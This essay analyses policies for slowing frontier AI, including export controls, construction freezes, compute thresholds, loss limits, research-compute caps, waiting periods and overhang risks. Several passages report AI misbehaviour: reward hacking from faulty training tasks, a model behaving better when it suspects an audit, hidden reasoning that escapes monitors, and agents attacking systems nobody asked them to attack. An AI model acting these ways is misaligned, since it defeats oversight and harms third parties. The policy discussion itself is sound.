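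The best evidence that copying matters is that GLM-5.5 was delayed after OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards against distillation in 2026. The link between the two rests on one unnamed source, which is weak evidence. The coming year is unlikely to settle whether copying matters, because Chinese developers are losing access to American models and to overseas chips at about the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also notes. If their progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which loss caused it.

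### Efficiency and money

The shortage of chips may also have pushed Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three to four times as large. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven.

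If the export controls prompted this work on efficiency, they offset part of their own effect. But Chinese companies also compete on price and would have wanted efficient models anyway. Several of them also release their models' weights, so American developers can study and adopt some of the same techniques, which would reduce any advantage the Chinese companies gained by discovering them.

The comparison could also overstate the effect of the controls, because Chinese developers have less money than their American rivals. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures cited by The Next Web. Without any controls, Chinese developers would have bought more advanced chips, but probably still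 far fewer than American developers. The controls may therefore explain only part of the chip shortage and of the gap between Chinese and American developers.

### Would scarcity affect frontier developers differently?

The Chinese case shows that a developer can stay within months of the frontier with a small fraction of the leaders' compute, as long as the leaders keep advancing and it can learn from their methods or outputs. Under a nationwide construction freeze, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would all run short of compute at the same time, with no stronger model to learn from. To advance the frontier, they would have to run the experiments that a follower can skip. Copying one another would help only the developers that were behind. They could also use their largest models to train smaller ones, but this would provide existing abilities with less compute rather than add new ones.

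By that reasoning, a given shortage of compute should slow a leader more than it has slowed Chinese developers. But under a freeze, the leaders' shortage would be much milder at first. OpenAI would keep compute comparable to all of China's, and Anthropic would still have enough for dozens of large training runs a year. These two differences have opposite effects, and the Chinese record doesn't show which effect is larger.

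Export controls also leave the world's supply of chips intact. Asian data centers have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, although some of the drop may have come before the new rule. Chips that one group of developers loses can go to its competitors, so controls on China may have slightly helped frontier developers in America. A construction freeze would instead leave developers everywhere competing for a smaller supply.

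An American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, even if they kept all their chips. They could keep advancing at their usual pace until they caught up with the American models. After that, they would have to find new methods themselves, with less compute for experiments than the Americans have.

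## How would limits on the models themselves work?

A direct limit applies to a model's training, capability or use, so a developer cannot escape it by moving chips to another building. The limits already in law only trigger duties such as testing and reporting. None of them sets a level of capability that a model may not exceed. Several proposals from late 2026 would go further:

| Limit | Measurement | Who checks it | What happens at the limit | Status |
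|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, 10^25 FLOP | Developer, then European Commission | Safety duties begin | Law |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute, 10^26 FLOP | Developer | Reporting duties begin | Law |
| Common loss limit | How well a pretrained model predicts text | Each developer | No stronger pretraining until monitoring improves | Proposal |
| Cap on research compute | Share of compute spent on improving models | Developer, then outside auditor | Extra compute goes to other uses | Proposal |
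| Waiting period | Days since training ended | Evaluators inside the company | No use in AI research until the period ends | 14 days at Anthropic (voluntary), 60 to 90 days proposed |
| International halt | Training compute and location of chips | Inspectors | Larger training runs are illegal | Proposal |

### Training-compute thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer calculates this total itself and must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European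 market.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 FLOP. A developer that trains a model above that threshold and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to 机器之心.

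A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, when no test of capability would work yet. An inspector can compare the reported total with the number of chips and the hours they ran.

But developers need less and less compute to train a strong model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so SB 53's reporting rules for frontier models do not apply to them, however capable they are. Anthropic still has to keep a safety framework if it has trained even one model with more compute than that, which it probably has.

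Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. At the sixfold yearly rate used earlier, this would offset about 15 months of algorithmic progress. To keep covering the same capabilities, lawmakers would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

Even the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is a poor guide to a model's capability. GPT-4, from 2023, exceeded it. Kimi K2 Thinking used less than half the threshold amount but scored 19 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that regulation would become more complicated as progress moved beyond pretraining, and recommended more transparency and closer oversight of technical bottlenecks.

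Existing laws have partial remedies. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data toward a model's total, so a small model trained on a larger one's outputs may still exceed the threshold.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes federal rules that would apply to developers as well as to individual models. The rules would add regular risk reports and independent evaluation to what California and New York already require. The Decoder reports that developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would keep developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The government could also block risky models, which neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold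 does by itself.

### A common limit on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would measure a new model's loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. No developer would train a model to a loss below the agreed limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki later told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

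OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, roughly the level at which the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.761 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words or word fragments.

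The recent speed of progress leaves little time to agree on a limit. Suppose developers set it at a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach the limit in about two and a half months at the newer rate, or almost a year and a half at the older one.

Pachocki favors loss because it summarizes many abilities in one number and keeps falling after models have mastered the usual benchmarks. It can also signal new abilities before anyone has written a test for them. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit.

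A loss limit would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

Developers could also raise a model's measured loss without hurting the finished product, by making small changes to the last stage of pretraining or to what the model learns to predict. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower a model's score on a general capability index, by contrast, they would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results.

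Kaplan is also concerned about safety. If developers could not improve pretraining, they might take a smaller pretrained model and apply much more reinforcement learning. A badly designed task can teach the model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and it has linked some recent failures to faulty ones.

As evidence, Kaplan cites automated audits of four Claude models that went through the same round of later training. Misaligned behavior fell as the pretrained models became stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The sample is small, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize a test, so it may have behaved better only because it suspected an audit.

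OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. A stronger pretrained model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has observed this, but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

A shared limit would also need a common scale, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data. Mowshowitz points out that developers also split text into fragments differently and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

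Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily create a common test set. They are more concerned that developers could manipulate their models' perplexity. They give the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z and would therefore have infinite perplexity. Auditors would catch that, but subtler cases could be hard to judge, so auditors would need to read a developer's training code and examine its data. Pachocki did not say who would do the auditing.

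Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as a starting point that developers could improve over time. But they think it's plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a loss limit would come too late to prevent one.

### Testing the finished model

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements of the finished model:

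- its score on a general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it;
- how much it speeds up AI research, and how much of that research people still do or supervise.

Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, so they could test unreleased models, which developers may already be using to build the next generation. For example, a limit of 180 on Anthropic's index would have allowed Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4, but not the company's unreleased November model, which scored 186.3.

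A developer learns a model's final score on capability tests only after training it, and by then the developer could use the model internally or someone could steal it. A capability limit would therefore have to cover internal use as well as release, and the developer would need good security before training began.

The evaluators would also need common rules for testing. Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings, so its published scores are not a fair basis for a shared limit.

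### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. They would limit the share of its compute that a company can spend on making models more capable. Their plan has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the hours used, who or what started it, and the code or data involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capability research and other uses.
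3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Once outsiders can verify the shares, the company moves compute from capability research to other work. Larsen and Dean give this example:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
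|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, capability research loses 70% of its compute, which equals about ten months of growth at the fourfold yearly rate used earlier. A 15% cap would remove about 13 months of growth. This is close to Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration caused by AI systems improving AI.

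A fixed cap would not keep slowing the growth of research compute after that. If a company's total compute quadrupled the next year, the 20% it could use for capability research would quadruple too. The cap delays growth in research compute only once, unless regulators keep lowering it or total compute stops growing.

The success of a limit on capability research depends on how it defines that research. A safer training method may also make a model more useful, and an experiment may serve both safety and capability research. Larsen and Dean would count any such work as capability research.

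Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar approach. They would rather count some harmless work toward the cap than leave out important research, and they would not worry much about jobs that use little compute. Counting everything an AI company does would be the simplest rule, but it would remove the incentive to move compute into safety work or serving customers.

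A cap that ignores small jobs would not stop people from finding methods that take little computing power to develop. Eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the methods in Barnett's catalog. The cap would still limit larger tests of such methods.

A company could misreport its compute, deliberately or by mistake. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that their basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability research could be using 26%, almost a third more. An error of that size would weaken the cap but not make it useless. No company has yet tested the full audit.

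The same records could help enforce other limits. An auditor who knows what each group of chips is doing can check whether a developer has trained a forbidden model or used a new model in research too early.

### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's voluntary steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in two essays in the fall of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worried that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

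Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside experts, such as METR's staff, work inside the company to check safety practices and report incidents. He compared these embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

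*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation for part of this plan. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally. Outside testing would also be mandatory. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

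The outline would also limit the speed of development with a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Evaluators would have that time to find problems, while researchers kept working with older models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

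Anthropic has already taken some steps voluntarily. Embedded evaluators have begun work there, and the company will try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that "advances the frontier". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

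These measures could have very different effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each would delay two milestones:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

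The figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer waiting period assumes the period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is stricter than Amodei's wording.

Lifland's model estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may release its next model six weeks later, but pausing one training run has little effect on progress if researchers keep finding better methods.

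OpenAI also reported pausing training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", in a November 30 essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. According to The Rupture Brief, the essay names no outside organization that verified the pause.

Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He suggests blocking models that become more capable without becoming safer. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible. He prefers a cap on research compute to Amodei's idea, because officials and companies would disagree about what counts as safe enough.

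### Antitrust law and broken promises

Antitrust law may prevent competing developers from agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could be one. A safety motive may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said the society should take it to Congress.

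Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Companies can jointly lobby Congress for a law, and a limit Congress imposed on all of them would not be a private agreement. A developer can also adopt a limit on its own, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan. Acting alone is legally safer, although a series of matching public promises could still lead to a lawsuit.

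A company that adopts a limit by itself can drop it. Anthropic decides for itself which models count as advancing the frontier, and it calls its 14-day wait an experiment. Embedded evaluators could reveal that the company had broken its promise, but they could not force it to stop.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a promised waiting period or cap would have some legal force if it were written into the framework. Larsen and Dean recommend putting compute disclosures in these frameworks first and later moving them to financial reports or another channel with greater liability.

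The legal force would be limited, however. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

A federal law could impose larger penalties and apply to every developer in the country. Amodei wants it to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, although he considers Anthropic's overall approach to safety inadequate.

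### International agreements with chip monitoring

An American law would not limit developers in China. Amodei supports talks with China but wants to keep export controls, and he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause first, to show it is serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement.

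The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Barnett works, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Training Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI models that the coalition considered safe.

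To enforce the limits, governments would start by registering every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and moving it to a monitored site, where inspectors could check what it was running. They would also track new chips from the factory. Sixteen H100s running at 40% utilization and 8-bit precision would take about two and a half years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a single unregistered cluster could not easily break the limit.

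A fixed limit would weaken as methods improved. If methods became six times more efficient each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today. The draft therefore bans research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would probably be the hardest part to enforce, because many useful methods need only eight H100s, half the number that would require registration. Chip inspections would not catch that research, so governments would also have to rely on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

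Plan A is an international slowdown that Lifland supports. According to backslashN, development would continue under monitoring, and developers would publish their new training methods. The plan assumes this is safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model with those methods.

Anthropic's disclosure that strong models can take less than 10^26 FLOP makes that assumption harder to defend. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would need to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, using 8-bit numbers and 40% utilization and assuming that methods improve sixfold a year:

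| Hidden H100s | Today's methods | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 years | 8 months | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 5 months | 3.5 weeks | 4 days |
| 100,000 | 2 weeks | 2.5 days | 10 hours |

Hiding 10,000 H100s may be feasible. That is about 1.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025. The group running them would also need skilled researchers and compute for experiments, although published methods would reduce the need for both.

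Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities require. He guesses that matching Fable 5.0's capabilities would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the latest methods, and that matching Fable 5.2's would take more. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had expected, and that the pause therefore could not last as long. Inspectors could monitor smaller clusters, as MIRI's draft already proposes, but they would have to find and inspect many more sites.

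## Would AI progress catch up once a pause ended?

Whether AI progress would catch up depends on what the pause restricted. If a government limited training while companies kept installing chips, developers could recover much of the lost progress within months after the limit ended. A freeze on data center construction would leave them without those chips. At the growth rates used earlier, a two-year freeze would set AI back by about 16 months.

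### The overhang argument

A compute overhang is a stock of chips or methods that developers could use to make much stronger models but don't, usually because a rule forbids it. When the rule ends, capability could jump. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a similar case from the 1990s, when the World Wide Web spread quickly because many homes and offices already had computers and modems. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that AI has little or no overhang today because developers keep reaching the limits of their hardware. A large overhang would therefore have to come from a new restriction.

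The argument was prominent in the debate over the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. *Is it time for a pause?*, a commentary from the same week, lists Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Supporters hoped researchers would use the time to make existing models safer.

Nora Belrose objected in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that such proposals did not cover hardware. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. If that continued through a ten-year pause, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power by the end, and developers could use the whole improvement at once. Belrose feared that a sudden jump would leave researchers too little time to find and correct faults in the new models. Lifting the pause gradually would make the jump smaller, but she doubted that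 governments would manage it.

A related objection is that pausing too early could leave less time for safety work when it matters most. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof describes a "critical window", when models are close enough to dangerous abilities for safety work to be most useful. A six-month pause before that window only delays its start. If developers then catch up quickly, they also pass through the window faster.

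However, faster catch-up is not necessarily more dangerous. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming human experts in every field. In the model, a pause early in this period can lower the total risk, because the developer resumes with more compute and spends less time at the later, riskier levels. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the total risk. The result for early pauses assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed.

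### Why catch-up might be incomplete

The main reply is that a pause would also slow the growth of the resources developers would need to catch up. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 essay, argues that a halt to large training runs would reduce demand for chips, chip factories, research and staff. Many of these take time to build up, and some steps can't start until others finish.

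One commenter on the essay disagreed and calculated that the largest training run could grow 32,000-fold over a three-year pause. He multiplied a 64-fold improvement in hardware by a 64-fold improvement in methods and an eightfold increase in spending. The hardware figure is much too high, because at Belrose's rate a dollar would buy only 2.3 times as much compute after three years.

The size of an overhang depends heavily on whether companies would keep buying more chips during a pause. The essay's point about falling demand is weaker now than in 2023. Sevilla found that customers' demand is outgrowing supply, so companies would have reason to keep ordering chips even if they couldn't train stronger models. They might order fewer, though, since most of Anthropic's compute goes to research.

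AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between the two, partly because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Stronger AI models also bring in revenue and help with research, and a pause would interrupt both.

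Historical evidence is thin. A contributor to the discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* examined the tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. Treaties limited the largest navies for much of the period between the world wars. The US Navy, and perhaps the Italian navy, showed signs of overhang in those years, but the other great powers' navies did not. The approach of war would have sped up shipbuilding even without the treaties.

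AI Impacts adds that the overhang argument doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive. Much of a construction freeze's effect is to raise the price of compute, although improved methods could still make the first data centers built afterward unusually valuable.

### A two-year example

If compute normally grows fourfold a year and better methods make it six times as effective each year, effective compute grows 24-fold a year. Without any limit, it would grow 576-fold in two years.

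Suppose a government caps the size of training runs for two years but lets developers use better methods. If those methods multiply effective compute by 6 each year, the best model on the last day has 6 × 6 = 36 times the effective compute of the best model at the start. The stock of chips has meanwhile grown 16-fold. Once the cap ends, a developer can use the whole stock for its next run and reach 36 × 16 = 576 times the starting effective compute, the same level it would have reached without the cap.

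A two-year construction freeze that also stops half-built sites gives the same figure of 36 on its last day if methods keep improving at the usual rate. But there are no unused chips to switch on when the freeze ends. Even the quickest new sites take about a year to build, so compute stays flat for at least another year while methods improve.

The table adds a complete halt to training and research, during which companies keep installing chips to serve customers. The last column converts the remaining shortfall into months of normal progress:

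| Two-year limit | Effective compute on the day it ends | One year later | Two years later | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 576 | 13,824 | 331,776 | None |
| Cap on training runs | 36 | 13,824 | 331,776 | None |
| Halt to training and research | 1 | 384 | 9,216 | 14 months |
| Construction freeze | 36 | 216 | 5,184 | 16 months |

Capability rises only with the logarithm of effective compute, so these multiples make the gains look larger than they are. A 24-fold increase adds about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. When the training cap ends, the 16-fold increase in available chips adds about 12 points, or ten months of normal progress. Developers could make this gain in the time it takes to train one model. After the construction freeze ends, progress continues at about eight points a year until new data centers open, then returns to 14 points a year without a similar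 jump.

The example assumes full catch-up after the training cap, the outcome most favorable to the overhang argument. If companies stopped increasing their spending during the cap and compute got cheaper at Belrose's rate, the stock of chips would grow 1.7-fold instead of 16-fold. The jump would then equal only about two months of progress.

The path without a limit may be too optimistic as well. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If slower development prevents some of these setbacks, a limit reduces progress by less than the table implies.

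### What could shorten or lengthen the delay?

The 16-month delay from a construction freeze also depends on the details. Each row below changes one assumption:

| Change to the construction freeze | Shortfall two years after it ends | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 64-fold | 16 months |
| Builders may finish half-built sites | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Owners may upgrade chips, adding 40% a year | 23-fold | 12 months |
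| New sites take 18 months instead of 12 | 128-fold | 18 months |
| The industry later regains half of the lost growth in compute | 8-fold | 8 months |
| Methods improve only 2.2-fold a year while compute is flat | 1,300-fold | 27 months |

The second row assumes that unfinished sites keep compute growing for the first year of the freeze. That year of growth offsets the year of construction after the freeze ends.

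**Stockpiled chips.** Chip factories could keep running while data center construction was paused. Companies could store the new chips and install them as soon as buildings were ready, which would make catch-up faster. But storing chips is expensive because they become outdated. New chips would do about 2.7 times as much work per watt as chips stored for three years. Large stockpiles therefore seem likely only if buyers expect a freeze to end soon.

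**Chips sold abroad.** If the United States alone stopped building data centers, other countries could buy some of the chips it would have used. American developers might rent those chips, so the pause would slow them less and leave them less to catch up on. The federal bill's export ban would block much of this. Without a ban, the chips would probably stay abroad after the freeze, and American developers would have to keep renting them or buy new ones.

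If a freeze on data center construction reduced chip orders, chipmakers would probably delay new factories, and chips could remain scarce after the freeze ended. One commenter on the 2023 essay favored restricting chip factories, arguing that if a large one opens five years late, nobody can make up the lost time as they could with software. A long freeze on data centers might have a similar effect without restricting factories directly.

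A freeze could drive investors away, but it could also raise the price of existing compute and make new data centers look more profitable. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats money that companies have not yet invested as a separate overhang, alongside hardware and software. Even with plenty of money, construction could take time to recover. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger projects take longer to complete and that uncertain returns discourage investors from funding one enormous expansion. To regain half of the lost growth within two years, the industry would have to increase its compute 32-fold, rather than fourfold, in the year after the first new sites opened, which looks very unlikely.

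**Unused methods.** During a construction freeze, developers would normally use better methods as soon as they found them, so few would be left unused when it ended. But some methods help only in larger training runs, so developers couldn't benefit from them until new data centers were built. Scarce compute could also lead researchers to look harder for efficient methods, as a comment on *Cruxes for overhang* suggests. If some of those methods also worked at larger scale, new data centers would bring a bigger gain than usual. Both effects could make progress faster than normal for a while after a freeze.

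The estimated delay also depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a threefold yearly gain for pretraining methods. At that rate, effective compute normally grows only 12-fold a year, and the same 64-fold shortfall takes 20 months to make up.

### An overhang can end a pause early

Unused compute also makes a pause harder to enforce while it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries whose compute keeps doubling every six months after they agree to stop improving their best models. One country starts six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months of forbidden work to reach the leader's level. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have less than half as long to discover the violation and respond.

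Inspections therefore have to become more thorough as the pause goes on. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months they cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan assumed the payoffs and costs rather than measuring them, so these figures are only illustrative. But the response time shrinks because compute keeps growing, so a hardware freeze in both countries would largely keep it from shrinking.

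Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar concern about Plan A, an international slowdown that would hold back software while compute kept growing. Compute would increase about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The plan's designers estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Compared with an explosion without the buildup, one that followed the agreement's collapse would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. By the same rule, the 16-fold growth in the two-year example would make an explosion about seven times as fast.

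Forethought leans toward the opposite order, starting with a ban on new compute and chip factories while methods improve slowly. Governments could later allow more hardware, whereas if they allowed the buildup first and then changed their minds, they would have to destroy valuable data centers and factories. Forethought accepts that better methods would leak to secret projects more easily than chips would. It also thinks gaining capability from more compute is probably safer than gaining it from better methods, since developers could use large models that reason in readable text.

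Overhangs as large as those in Plan A would require a long international agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) estimates that China would catch up in about a year if only the United States halted progress. American compute would grow about fourfold in that time, so a pause that ended when China caught up would leave a much smaller overhang than Plan A.

### Pause, slowdown or one-time delay?

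In the two-year example, only the halt to training and research pauses progress. It stops the best models from improving for 24 months, but developers regain about ten of those months as soon as they can use their new chips, so the result is a one-time delay of about 14 months.

While they last, the cap on training runs and the construction freeze both slow AI progress without stopping it, because methods keep improving. If developers catch up fully after the cap ends, it leaves no delay. The construction freeze keeps slowing progress for a year or more after the law changes, until new data centers open, and then leaves a one-time delay. An abrupt repeal therefore matters less for the construction freeze than for the training cap.

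To slow progress for longer, a limit has to stay in force. felipecalerof and AI Impacts both suggest a training cap that rises gradually. If the cap allowed training compute to double each year instead of quadrupling, unused chips would still accumulate, but more slowly. After two years, developers would have four times as much compute as they were allowed to use for training. If the cap then suddenly ended, that surplus would be worth about five months of normal progress.

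## Which lever slows frontier AI more, and at what cost?

A strict national limit on either data center construction or frontier AI development itself could delay frontier AI by about a year. Direct limits on development would act sooner, target frontier research more precisely and do less harm to other uses of computing. Construction limits are easier to check, and cities, counties and states can impose them without waiting for Congress, but these local and state halts delay frontier AI by a few weeks at most.

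### How much delay could each limit cause?

| Limit | Estimated delay to AI | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|
| One-year ban in one state | 5–10 hours | The state |
| Texas permit freeze, January to September 2027 | Up to 23 days | Texas |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days before new models help with research | 2 months | Congress |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | About 1 year | Congress |
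| Two-year national construction freeze | 16 months | Congress |
| Two-year halt to training and research | 14 months | Congress |

The estimate of 5 to 10 hours comes from computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but disputes many environmental claims about data centers, cites it and notes that it assumes nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. Under the growth account used earlier, this delay corresponds to losing 0.2% to 0.4% of the world's compute, which is plausible for a small state but too low for Texas. The other rows repeat estimates from earlier sections. Those estimates use different methods and milestones, so they support only a rough ranking.

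The construction freeze leaves a slightly longer delay than the complete halt because developers have no new chips waiting when the freeze ends. But the halt slows progress far more while the limits last. It keeps the best models at the same capability level for two years, whereas under the freeze they would gain 7 to 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Comparison by criteria

| Criterion | Building limits | Direct limits |
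|---|---|---|
| Time before they take effect | A year or more if half-built sites may open | Days or weeks once a law is in force |
| Precision | Low | Moderate to high |
| Leakage | To other counties, states and countries | To foreign developers and hidden clusters |
| Ease of checking | Easy for new buildings, hard for chip upgrades | Hard without access to company records |
| Resistance to algorithmic progress | Weak | Weak for FLOP thresholds, stronger for limits on capability or research |
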